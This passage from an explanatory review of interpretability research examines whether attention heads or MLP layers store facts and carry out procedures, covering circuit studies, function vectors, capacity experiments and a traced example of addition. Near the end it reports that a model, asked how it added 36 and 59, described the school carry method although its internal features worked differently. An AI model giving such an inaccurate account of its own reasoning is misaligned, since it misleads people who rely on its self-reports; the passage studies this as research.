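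When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit preserved 87 per cent of the difference between the two names' scores. If the model uses repetition to rule out "John", as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. After they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day", the model scored the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent. Adding another mention of "John" instead caused almost no errors.

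However, all the MLP layers worked normally in these tests. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLP computations that Wang and colleagues did not investigate. Their account of the heads also had gaps, because disabling certain combinations of heads affected the circuit very differently than it affected the full model.

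### Function vectors

Name movers can only output a name from the prompt. In "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the answer should be "late", which the prompt does not contain, and the model has to infer the task from the examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few heads carry a representation of the task. For antonyms in GPT-J, their method was:

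1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of antonyms, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with mismatched examples, which don't demonstrate any task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head and for many tasks, and keep the 10 heads, out of 448, with the largest average effect.
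4. Add up these heads' average outputs for antonyms. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

In symbols, the function vector for a task t is:

v(t) = Σ āₕ(t)

The sum runs over the chosen heads h, and āₕ(t) is the average output of head h on prompts that demonstrate t.

When the new prompt contained no examples, adding the vector raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. These figures include only questions the model had answered correctly with ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x 0.3 per cent of the time without the vector and 67.7 per cent with it. *Task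 Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) later applied the extraction method to Llama 3 models.

Todd and colleagues say that a function vector triggers a task but doesn't perform it. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the layers after the insertion point must carry out the task. One of the six tasks was naming a country's capital. The same vector works for every country, so it can't supply the association between France and Paris. Other weights must do that, perhaps those of the MLP layers. The search also covered only attention heads, so it could not show whether MLP layers help to identify the task.

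A head's output depends on where it reads and what it copies. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) separates the two by swapping only attention patterns, which are the shares of attention each position receives. The experiment used pairs of checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) that respond differently to biasing cues in a prompt. Giving one checkpoint the other's middle-layer attention patterns shifted its behaviour a long way towards the other's, with a transfer measure of 0.61 to 0.73, compared with −0.29 to 0.14 for ten control sets of layers. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct. The samples had fewer than 60 questions, but the result is direct evidence that routing can determine an answer.

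### Freezing one part and training the rest

In an ordinary model, all the parts learn together, which makes it hard to tell what each of them had to learn. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, instead trained Llama-style transformers from scratch with some weights fixed at random values. They compared a standard model with three variants:

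- Frozen-MLP keeps the matrices of the MLP layers random.
- Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices random, but the value matrices and MLP layers learn.
- MixiT replaces the attention pattern with a fixed random one, so each head mixes positions in the same way whatever the text.

In the memorisation task, the model had to learn 262,144 random pairs during training, so these were facts in the sense defined earlier. In the retrieval task, the prompt listed up to 30 random pairs and then repeated one key, and the model had to give that key's partner. A harder version chained several of these lookups.

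| Test | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation, accuracy | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Memorisation, bits per trainable parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |
| Retrieval, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Chained retrieval, accuracy | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Wikipedia text, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | not reported | 3.07 | 3.73 |

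Freezing the MLP layers ruined memorisation but left retrieval intact, while fixing the attention pattern ruined retrieval but preserved much of memorisation. The frozen-MLP model has only half as many trainable parameters as the standard model, but that doesn't fully explain its poor memorisation, because it also stored less per parameter. These results fit the familiar view that MLP layers store facts and attention carries out procedures. However, the networks were trained separately on each task, and a language model that learns everything at once might divide the work differently.

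Attention also helped with memorisation. Frozen-QK has 8 per cent fewer trainable parameters than the standard model, but it memorised only 69 per cent of the pairs. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and the MLP layers store knowledge together, with the MLP layers contributing more.

Frozen-QK's success at retrieval makes it harder to argue that procedures are located in attention weights. The model formed induction heads even though its query and key matrices, which determine where a head reads, stayed at their random initial values. Queries and keys also depend on the vectors that enter those matrices, so training could adjust the other weights, including the value matrices and the initial token vectors, until the random matrices produced useful matches. The heads ran the procedure, but what the model had learned about where to read was in those other weights. The model also came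 fairly close to the standard one on Wikipedia text, so ordinary language modelling doesn't seem to require much learning in the query and key matrices either.

### How training could produce the division

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied why the parts of a language model come to specialise. They distinguish distributional associations, which depend only on the last token (such as predicting "the" after "to"), from in-context reasoning, which combines several tokens.

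Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that required both a learned association and information from the context. A trigger token occurred several times in each sequence. Half the time, a target token specific to that sequence followed it, and half the time, a generic token shared by all sequences did. The model learned to predict the generic token about half the time, but when the researchers removed the second MLP layer, it predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The MLP layer had learned that the generic token follows the trigger, while attention in the second layer read from the targets and not the generic tokens.

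The model learned the generic token first, and a simplified one-layer model helps explain why. Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly each part favours the generic token after one step of training:

MLP: η₁ · α

attention: η₂ · α̂ / N

Here N is the number of ordinary tokens in the vocabulary, η₁ and η₂ are learning rates, α is the frequency of the generic token after the trigger, and α̂ is nearly equal to α. With equal learning rates, the effect on attention is about N times weaker, and random variation between training sequences hides it unless there are many sequences. The MLP layer therefore learns the easy association, and attention can specialise in finding the target. Without an MLP layer, attention's value matrix learned both, so the specialisation results from training and not from a limit on what attention can store.

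Chen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in pretrained models using LASER, an existing method that approximates a weight matrix using only its strongest directions. In Pythia-1B, truncating MLP weights this way lowered the probability of "the" after "Madrid is located in" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. They also tested larger models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, varying the number of worked examples in the prompt.

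| Accuracy before → after truncation | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1% | 72.2 → 74.4% | 78.2 → 77.0% | 82.7 → 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 → 46.1% | 50.0 → 50.7% | 57.6 → 55.9% | 56.0 → 53.8% |

Truncation helped with one or two examples but hurt performance with eight, the standard number for this test. If MLP layers mainly interfered with reasoning, truncating them should have helped in the standard setting too. Chen and colleagues class the Madrid result as reasoning because the answer depends on both "Madrid" and "located in", but Madrid's association with Spain is a fact by the definition used here. Removing part of the MLP weights made that fact easier to recall. The fact might be stored in the remaining MLP directions or in attention, and the experiment does not show which. It gives stronger evidence that MLP layers store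 habits of word order than that they store facts.

### The output projection and mathematical reasoning

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, propose that reasoning depends mainly on attention's output matrix, which writes the heads' results into the residual stream. They compared models before and after training on long worked solutions. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the output matrices had changed at least twice as much as any other kind of matrix.

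Shao and Wu then transplanted matrices from a trained reasoning model into its 1.5-billion-parameter base model. With the reasoning model's output matrices, the base model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 6.7 to 20 per cent, close to the reasoning model's 23.3 per cent. The competition has only 30 problems, so the base model went from two correct answers to six. Transplanting the query, key and value matrices, or the MLP layers, reduced the score to zero. At 7 billion parameters, transplanting the output matrices brought no notable gain. They suspect a mismatch in the normalisation weights, but transplanting those as well did not help.

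Shao and Wu also trained only some of the weights of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 worked solutions. Training the output matrices, together with the normalisation weights, the initial token vectors and the unembedding, gave 36.7 per cent on AIME. Training all the weights gave the same score on AIME but a higher one on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with 59.1 per cent against 52.0. Shao and Wu report no run that trained only the MLP layers in place of the output matrices, so the comparison shows that the output matrices are a good place to train reasoning, but not that they are the only one.

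Shao and Wu also damaged the matrices in layers 5 to 30 of a 32-billion-parameter model. The model could still hold a sensible conversation without its output matrices, but damage to the MLP layers produced nonsense. They infer that the output matrices handle reasoning and the other matrices handle conversation. This evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because the table of results reflects a single conversation. An intact conversation also doesn't show that the damage removed the model's ability to reason.

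Later work suggests a smaller role for the output matrix. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) removed selected directions from the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the average damage on five reasoning tasks. The damage was 19.5 for query and key matrices, 15.3 for MLP layers and 11.6 for value and output matrices, compared with 2.0 for matched random removal. The ranking is uncertain because the amount removed differed across the three groups, and the study was not a replication of Shao and Wu's experiments. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the output matrix dominates reasoning.

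Studies of what training changes also point to both attention and the MLP layers. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examined Olmo-3-7B after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The changes to both attention and MLP output matrices acted through only one or two main directions on average. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that reinforcement learning shifted the outputs of both attention and the MLPs gradually across the layers, with slightly larger shifts in the MLPs. By contrast, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reported that new attention heads join the circuits for mathematical problems after training on worked solutions, and that fewer join after reinforcement learning. That analysis focuses on heads, so it is evidence that attention changes, but weaker evidence that attention changes more than the MLP layers do.

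### Copying and transforming

The procedures that researchers have traced to individual heads mostly copy or select tokens. An induction head copies a token from the prompt, and a name mover outputs one of two names. Heads are suited to this because, once the attention pattern is fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum of vectors that have all passed through the same matrices. The pattern can depend on the text in complicated ways, but it only sets the weights in that sum.

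Many procedures require more than moving information between positions. To complete "36 + 59 =", a model has to handle a carry and produce 95, which is not in the prompt. Heads can bring the two numbers to the same position, but the model still has to compute the right digits from them. MixiT learned to add ten-digit numbers with perfect accuracy, although its attention could only mix positions in a fixed way. Addition therefore did not require learned routing in that network, and the MLP layers probably did the rest of the computation.

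## The case that attention weights also hold facts

An attention head in one of Elhage and colleagues' small models linked "Israel" to "Knesset", but that model had no MLP layers to store the link. Researchers who think that heads and MLP layers both store facts and carry out procedures argue that attention also stores facts in ordinary models, which have MLP layers. Some of them have calculated how many facts attention weights can hold, while others have looked for facts in the heads of trained language models.

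### A head as an associative memory

Multiplying a head's value and output matrices gives a single matrix W, the output-value matrix. It can store N facts if it is a sum with one term per fact:

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

Here eᵢ is the vector of a subject, such as France, and uᵢ is a vector that raises the score of the right answer, such as "Paris". Each term is an outer product, a matrix that contains every entry of uᵢ multiplied by every entry of eᵢ. When the head reads the vector of subject j, it writes:

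W eⱼ = Σᵢ uᵢ (eᵢ · eⱼ)

The output is a weighted blend of all the stored answers, as in Garcia and colleagues' MLP memory, but without neurons.

Two facts and a stream of two numbers are enough for an example:

e_France = (1, 0), u_Paris = (1, 0)

e_Japan = (0.6, 0.8), u_Tokyo = (0, 1)

The sum of the two outer products is a matrix with the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the vector for France gives (1, 0.6), so "Paris" scores 1 and "Tokyo" 0.6. The vector for Japan gives (0.6, 1), so "Tokyo" scores higher. Both answers are right, but the wrong city also scores fairly high because the vectors for the two countries overlap. The overlap also makes the facts harder to edit separately. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in the first term would slightly change the head's output for Japan.

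In a wide residual stream, random vectors overlap much less, and such a matrix can store many facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the number grows almost in proportion to d², the number of entries in W, if the vectors are random and every subject has a different answer. With perpendicular vectors, W could store only d facts. A single head's capacity is roughly proportional to d_h · d, because its value matrix first compresses the vector from d dimensions to a smaller number, d_h.

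### Storing the same facts in either part

A real prompt also contains a relation, such as "capital", and words that don't matter. Nichani and colleagues therefore studied an artificial task in which a subject token and a relation token appear at random places among noise tokens, and the model has to give the answer for that pair. With S subjects and R relations, there are S · R facts to learn. They proved that there are two ways for a one-layer transformer to answer every prompt correctly.

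One way to store facts uses only attention. The query and key matrices make the heads read from the subject and relation tokens and ignore the noise. The output-value matrices then make each of these tokens raise the scores of all the answers associated with it. "France" raises the scores of "Paris" and "euro", and "capital" raises those of "Paris" and "Tokyo". "Paris" gets the highest score because both tokens raise it. The proof assumes that no two relations share an answer, so both tokens can raise the score of only one answer.

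The other way uses the MLP layer as the store. The heads copy the vectors of the subject and the relation to the last position, and the MLP layer maps their sum to the answer. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main conditions for perfect recall are:

attention only: H · d_h ≥ S + R, and d ≥ max(R, D)

attention and MLP: H · d_h ≥ S + R, and m · d ≥ S · R

H is the number of heads, m is the number of neurons, and D is the largest number of different answers for any relation. The first condition is the same in both cases because only the heads can find the subject and the relation. Either the attention heads or the MLP layer can store the facts in this task.

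Nichani and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained such models. The number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its total number of parameters, across many ratios of attention to MLP parameters. On a set of 1,024 facts, they could exchange MLP parameters for attention parameters and keep accuracy near 100 per cent, as long as enough attention parameters remained. They also proved that a simplified model with only attention can learn the facts through gradient descent, the usual training method. If there are many more subjects than relations, this model first learns which answers fit the relation and only later learns to use the subject. Early in training, when asked for the capital of France, it will name a capital, but not necessarily the right one.

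Nichani and colleagues obtained these results for facts without structure and subjects that are single tokens. Their main theorem also uses random token vectors that training doesn't adjust. They leave open to what extent larger models store facts this way.

### The capacity of attention layers alone

Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, studied single attention layers without an MLP layer. Counting the facts in a database can overstate how much a layer has to store. For example, if most people in the database live in the country where they were born, the layer can use much of the same information for country of birth and country of residence. Wong therefore measured databases by their rank, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to reproduce them. A database with eight facts about people's countries and those countries' currencies had a rank of 5.

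Wong estimated that a layer's rank is at least:

d + H · d_vo

Here d_vo is the inner width of the output-value matrices. The estimate does not include the width of the query and key matrices because only the value and output matrices hold the content of the facts.

To test this, Wong trained tiny layers, with streams of at most six numbers, on random databases of up to 200 facts. Across 3,947 pairings of layer and database, layers with a higher estimated rank generally memorised more. When the top-ranked token counted as the answer, layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 could memorise databases with a rank of about 80. When the right token also needed a probability of at least 0.95, layers could memorise only databases with a rank up to one to two times their own. At a fixed number of parameters, layers did better with wider value and output matrices and narrower query and key matrices.

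If larger models behave the same way, a single attention head could hold both a procedure for finding the relevant token and facts about that token, in different matrices. The experiments are too small to establish this, but they do show how hard it would be to read such facts from the weights. Even in an example that Wong built by hand, one output-value matrix produced two tables of facts without resembling either.

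### Counting bits of knowledge

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information complete transformers can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. Because these details were random, they could calculate that the biographies contained 47.6 bits of information per person, excluding names.

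A model may know these details only partly, so they calculated the stored information from its losses:

bits = N · log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N · log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ the number of possible combinations of details. The model's loss is p₁ on the names and p₂ on the details. If the model predicts every detail perfectly, p₂ is zero and the details add the full 47.6 bits per person. If it gives every combination equal probability, e^p₂ equals S₀ and the details add no bits. In a set of a million people, storing which names occur adds about 7 bits per person, bringing the total to roughly 55 million bits.

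Dividing the bits by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity ratio. In models based on GPT-2, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, the ratio peaked at about 2 bits per parameter and never exceeded 2.3. A model would therefore need about 27 million parameters to store the facts about the million people. Reaching 2 bits per parameter required the training data to state each fact 1,000 times, usually in different words. With only 100 repetitions, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. After further training, the models could also answer questions such as when a person was born, so they hadn't just memorised sentences.

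Allen-Zhu and Li then shrank the MLP layers to a quarter of their size, or removed them altogether. When each fact was repeated 1,000 times in training, neither change affected the capacity ratio. This is strong evidence that training can put facts into attention weights at the same density as into MLP weights. The smaller models still had less total capacity. Removing the MLP layers from the standard design takes away two thirds of each layer's parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter the remaining weights can hold only a third as much.

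MLP layers mattered more when training was shorter. With 100 repetitions, shrinking them still had a negligible effect, but removing them lowered the capacity ratio by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention may therefore store as much per parameter as MLP layers but need more repetitions to do so. Dong and colleagues' frozen-MLP model also memorised poorly, but its random MLP layers were still active and may have interfered with recall. That could not happen in a model without MLP layers.

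### Facts in the token vectors

Attention and MLP layers aren't the only places where a transformer can store facts. In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given number of random facts. They used up to 40,000 repetitions of each fact and tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies had. Over a range from 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts:

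d = 2.756 · ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

The model for the largest set had only 4,617 attention and MLP parameters. Each of the set's 49,920 facts had 16,640 possible answers, so each fact held about 14 bits and the whole set about 700,000. Even at 32 bits each, 4,617 parameters can hold only about 148,000 bits, so most of the information must have been in the token vectors, which were also trainable and made up 99 per cent of all parameters. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for sets of 1,560 facts or more, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

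A further experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 but spread them over fewer entities and more relations, so that the model had fewer token vectors. The necessary width rose from 6 with 9,216 entities to 45 with 96 entities, as one would expect if the other weights have to store what the token vectors cannot. Ordinary language models have much less room for facts in their token vectors, because their vocabulary is fixed and most names span several tokens. But for common words, such as the names of large countries, part of a fact may be stored in the token vectors that the heads and neurons take as input.

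### Heads that add up evidence

The studies above used models trained on artificial facts. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined how Pythia 2.8B, a language model trained on ordinary text, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They calculated how much each attention head directly raised the score of each possible answer, and how much of that increase came from attending to the subject ("The Colosseum") or the relation ("is in the country of").

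Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their effect from the subject as from the relation. They raise the scores of certain attributes whatever the question. When the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's country, one of them still raised "basketball". Relation heads have the opposite ratio and raise many answers that fit the relation. After "has the capital city", they raised a range of cities by about the same amounts whichever country the prompt named. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the end of the prompt also raised many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

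The model gets its answer by adding up these contributions, few of which would be enough alone. This resembles Nichani and colleagues' attention-only solution, where "Paris" scored highest because both "France" and "capital" raised its score. But the heads in that theoretical construction read plain token vectors, so the output-value matrix has to hold the link between France and Paris. Chughtai and colleagues found that subject heads in Pythia read vectors that earlier MLP layers had already enriched, as in the three-step account of recall. A head that raises "basketball" may only be translating information about basketball that the MLP layers had added to the vector for Michael Jordan. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) describes such heads in the same way and calls them mover heads.

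Relation heads are a better candidate for storage in attention, because they link a phrase to a list of sports or cities. But MLP layers may have prepared the vector that these heads read. The list also holds only general knowledge of which words are cities, not which city belongs to which country. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, hand-written set of facts and found preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

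### Reading facts from the weights

If a head stores facts itself, it should be possible to find them in its weights without running the model. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, did this by multiplying three matrices:

M = E · W_VO · U

E contains the initial vectors of all tokens, W_VO is the head's output-value matrix (in the order that suits row vectors), and U is the unembedding. The entry of M in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" measures how strongly the head would raise the logit of "Paris" if it read the initial vector for "France". Elhelo and Geva scored each head by the share of countries whose capital was among the top-ranked tokens in the country's row. In most models they used the top ten tokens, and a head qualified if its score was at least 15 per cent. They repeated this for 20 relations and six models,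 including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 70B.

The scores generally agreed with what the heads did when the model ran. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for capitals but only about 0.45 for the places where people in various occupations work. Elhelo and Geva then set the outputs of the best-scoring heads to zero and compared the damage with the damage from removing random heads.

| Heads removed for | Accuracy before | After removing these heads | After removing random heads | Other tasks, before → after removing these heads |
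|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89 → 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89 → 89% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91 → 74% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83 → 79% |

The heads for capitals are necessary for naming capitals, and removing them did no harm to the other tasks. That alone doesn't show that they store the capitals, because removing heads that only fetch them from elsewhere would have the same effect. The mappings in M are better evidence, because they connect "France" to "Paris" without any MLP layer in between. The association is therefore in the head's weights together with the token vectors. It is harder to say how much of it is in the head. If the token vectors of countries and capitals are arranged in similar patterns, one simple transformation could turn the vectors of many countries into those of their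 capitals, and the head would not need a separate entry for each.

The method also covers only pairs of single tokens. It could reveal a link between "France" and "Paris", but not between "Michael Jordan" and "basketball", because no row of M represents his full name. The 15 per cent threshold is low, so a head can qualify while missing most of the capitals.

### Whole circuits and their history

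In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for all the connections a model needs for a certain kind of fact, rather than for single heads. They went through the connections between heads and MLP layers one by one, set each to zero, and kept only those whose removal made the right answer noticeably less probable. In GPT-2 medium, the circuits contained less than 10 per cent of the connections. On the facts used to find them, the answer was among the ten top-ranked tokens 73 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the full model. On other facts, the circuits scored 47 per cent and the full model 44 per cent. Random circuits of the same size scored zero.

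The averages combine very different results. On the test facts about capitals, both the circuit and the full model scored zero, while the circuit for countries' languages scored 75 per cent and the full model 16. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components in the full model interfered.

The circuits contained both heads and MLP layers, spread over much of the network. Yao and colleagues conclude that the two encode knowledge together. Finding heads in a circuit is weak evidence that they store facts, because a circuit would also include heads that only carry information to the end of the prompt.

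How a circuit develops during training might help distinguish storing facts from carrying them. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked the components involved in recalling 160 facts as OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads, was trained. They compared 40 versions from the first 838 billion tokens of training with the final model, which was trained on about 2.7 trillion. The number of heads that contributed rose from 113 to 423. Of these, 233 contributed to the text in general, 78 only to answers for a certain relation, and 99 only to answers for particular facts.

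The heads for particular facts changed most. Even in the last version before the final model, their overlap with the final set was just 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. The MLP layers were more stable. This turnover seems to fit the view that heads carry facts and MLP layers store them, since a head that stored a fact might be expected to keep contributing for as long as the model knew it. But nearly 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate those two versions, ample time for a model to move a fact from one head to another. The comparison with MLP layers is also uneven, because Hakimi and colleagues counted each head and each whole MLP layer as one component, and a layer with thousands of neurons can stay in use while the neurons that matter change.

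### What a trained model does with its capacity

Defenders of the modular view can accept that attention weights are able to hold facts but argue that this doesn't show where trained language models mainly store them. A model with both attention and MLP layers may store facts differently from one with only attention.

There is good evidence for this reply. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the value matrix learned an association when there was no MLP layer, but when there was one, the MLP layer learned it first. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models without MLP layers fell behind when each fact appeared only 100 times. Ordinary training text mentions many facts less often than that, so these facts may be the most likely to be stored in MLP layers. In Pythia 2.8B, Nanda and colleagues could still read an athlete's sport after removing all attention from layer 2 onwards, which leaves little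 for later heads to store about that athlete.

The reply is most convincing for people and other subjects whose names have several tokens. A head can only look up such a name after earlier layers have combined the tokens into one vector, and by then the MLP layers may have added the facts. The reply is less convincing for countries and other common subjects with single-token names, where Elhelo and Geva found the associations in the heads' own weights and the token vectors. Training also repeats facts about these subjects very often, and under that condition attention stored as much per parameter as MLP layers did. Research on factual recall often uses capitals as examples, which may make attention look like a larger store than it is for most facts.

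The claim that only MLP layers store facts is therefore hard to defend, though MLP layers plausibly store most of them. Allen-Zhu and Li's method cannot determine the MLP layers' share, because it gives one total for the whole network and requires training data whose information content is known exactly.

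## The case that MLP layers also carry out procedures

Researchers who think that heads and MLP layers share both jobs also claim that MLP layers carry out procedures as well as storing facts. The best tests of this claim are tasks where the model has to work out the answer rather than copy it from the prompt, such as comparing or adding two numbers.

### Comparing two years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model splits these years into two tokens, so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. Hanna and colleagues scored the model by adding up the probabilities of all the years after the start year and subtracting those of the other years. A model that put all its probability on later years would score 100 per cent. GPT-2 small averaged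 81.7 per cent over 10,000 sentences.

They searched for the circuit with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes what a component sends through some of its connections but not others. They took the replacement activations from the same sentences with the start year changed to one ending in 01. A component that normally makes years after 32 more likely will then do the same for all years after 01, including impossible ones such as 1715.

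The circuit consists of seven attention heads and the last four of the 12 MLP layers. The heads read the start year and write it to the end of the prompt. Their output raises the score of "32" more than that of any other token, although 32 is not a valid answer, so the comparison must happen afterward, in the MLP layers. The first of the four MLP layers mostly prepares the input of the others. The next two raise the scores of exactly the years after 32, and the last raises the scores of roughly the first 50 years after the start, which keeps the war to a plausible length.

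When only this circuit received the real sentences and the rest of the model received the 01 versions, the score was still 72.7 per cent. When the inputs were swapped, the score fell to −36.6 per cent, so the model mostly chose impossible years.

No single neuron can make the comparison, because its output vector always favours the same years, but several neurons added together can. Suppose one neuron makes all the years after 40 more likely and another does the same for all the years after 70. If the first is active when the start year is 40 and the second when it is 70, the years after the start year are favoured in both cases. In one of the MLP layers, the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons together produced a rough version of greater-than, and adding more neurons sharpened it.

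The circuit also worked on other prompts, recovering 98.8 per cent of the model's performance on sentences that gave the year something started and called for the year it ended, and 88.9 per cent on sentences about price ranges. When given the year a war ended and prompted for the year it started, GPT-2 small used the same circuit and wrongly predicted later years. On "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY stands for any two digits, the circuit would have given the right answer, but the model repeated YY instead of using it.

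Hanna and colleagues concede that the circuit could be a lookup table, in which the MLP layers have memorised the later years for each start year. They did find that the heads' outputs arrange the years in order, which a real comparison might use. However, removing the linearly readable information about the start year from those outputs lowered the score only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent. They place the mechanism between memorisation and a general mathematical ability.

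### Arithmetic and factual recall in the same model

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, compared arithmetic with factual recall, mainly in GPT-J. They asked questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" and replaced the output of one MLP or attention layer with that layer's output on a question with different numbers.

The largest effects were in the first MLP layer at the two numbers, in attention layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and in the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token. This pattern suggests that attention brings the numbers to the end of the prompt and that later MLP layers compute the result. But the late MLP layers might instead only pass the numbers on.

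To distinguish these possibilities, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Because the numbers differ, a component that carries them should still have an effect, while one that carries only the result should have almost none. They calculated the share of the total effect of all MLP outputs, measured on a logarithmic scale, that came from the second half of the layers at the last token.

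| Questions put to GPT-J | Share from late MLP layers at the last token |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, different results | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic, same result | 4.4% |
| Finding a number stated in the prompt | 8.7% |
| Facts, such as which country a city is the capital of | 4.2% |

The late MLP layers' share of the effect fell sharply when the result stayed the same, while the effects of attention kept much the same pattern across layers. The late MLP layers therefore produce the result, which the prompt does not contain. They contributed little when the model only had to find a number in the prompt, so they do more than handle numbers. The share fell in the same way in Pythia 2.8B and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA.

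For factual questions, the main effect was in early MLP layers at the subject's tokens, as Meng and colleagues also found. GPT-J thus uses MLP layers for both facts and arithmetic, but at different depths and token positions. Training can also increase the role of late MLP layers in arithmetic. After Stolfo and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on three-number problems, its accuracy reached about 40 per cent, and the late MLP layers' share of the effect rose from 13.5 to 24.7 per cent.

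They also tested whether the two tasks use the same parts of a single MLP layer, layer 19. They ranked the 4,096 dimensions of its output by their effect on each task and compared the top 400. Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared 50 per cent of their top dimensions, while arithmetic and facts shared 9 to 10 per cent, which is what two random rankings would give. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that the same neurons handle both tasks, because the test ranked output dimensions rather than neurons. GPT-J has 16,384 neurons per layer, and each can write to all 4,096 dimensions.

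### Adding 36 and 59

Knowing which layers produce a sum does not explain how they produce it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, arrived at individual answers. The researchers trained a second network whose 30 million features stand in for the MLP neurons. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many have a recognisable meaning. For each prompt, the researchers calculated which features made other features more active and which made the answer more likely.

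On "36+59=", they found two main paths that work in parallel:

1. The rough path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. The exact path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for adding two such numbers. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
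3. The two results together raise "95".

Together, the two imprecise results can determine one precise answer. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5. The model does not need a separate carry step, because the rough estimate already includes the extra ten. When asked how it got 95, however, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

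The model uses its feature for adding a 6 and a 9 in much more than written sums, although the feature resembles a single entry in a table of one-digit sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 should have appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model gave the year as 1998 instead.

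The model can also use a sum without giving it as the answer. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 make "9" a more likely answer but also feed into the features that produce 27. Other features respond to the form of the expression and help the model treat 9 as an intermediate result.

These are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues report a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their second network reproduces the original imperfectly. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, so it could miss the part of a procedure that involves selecting which tokens to use information from, and it may make the MLP layers' role look larger than it is.

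### A bag of heuristics

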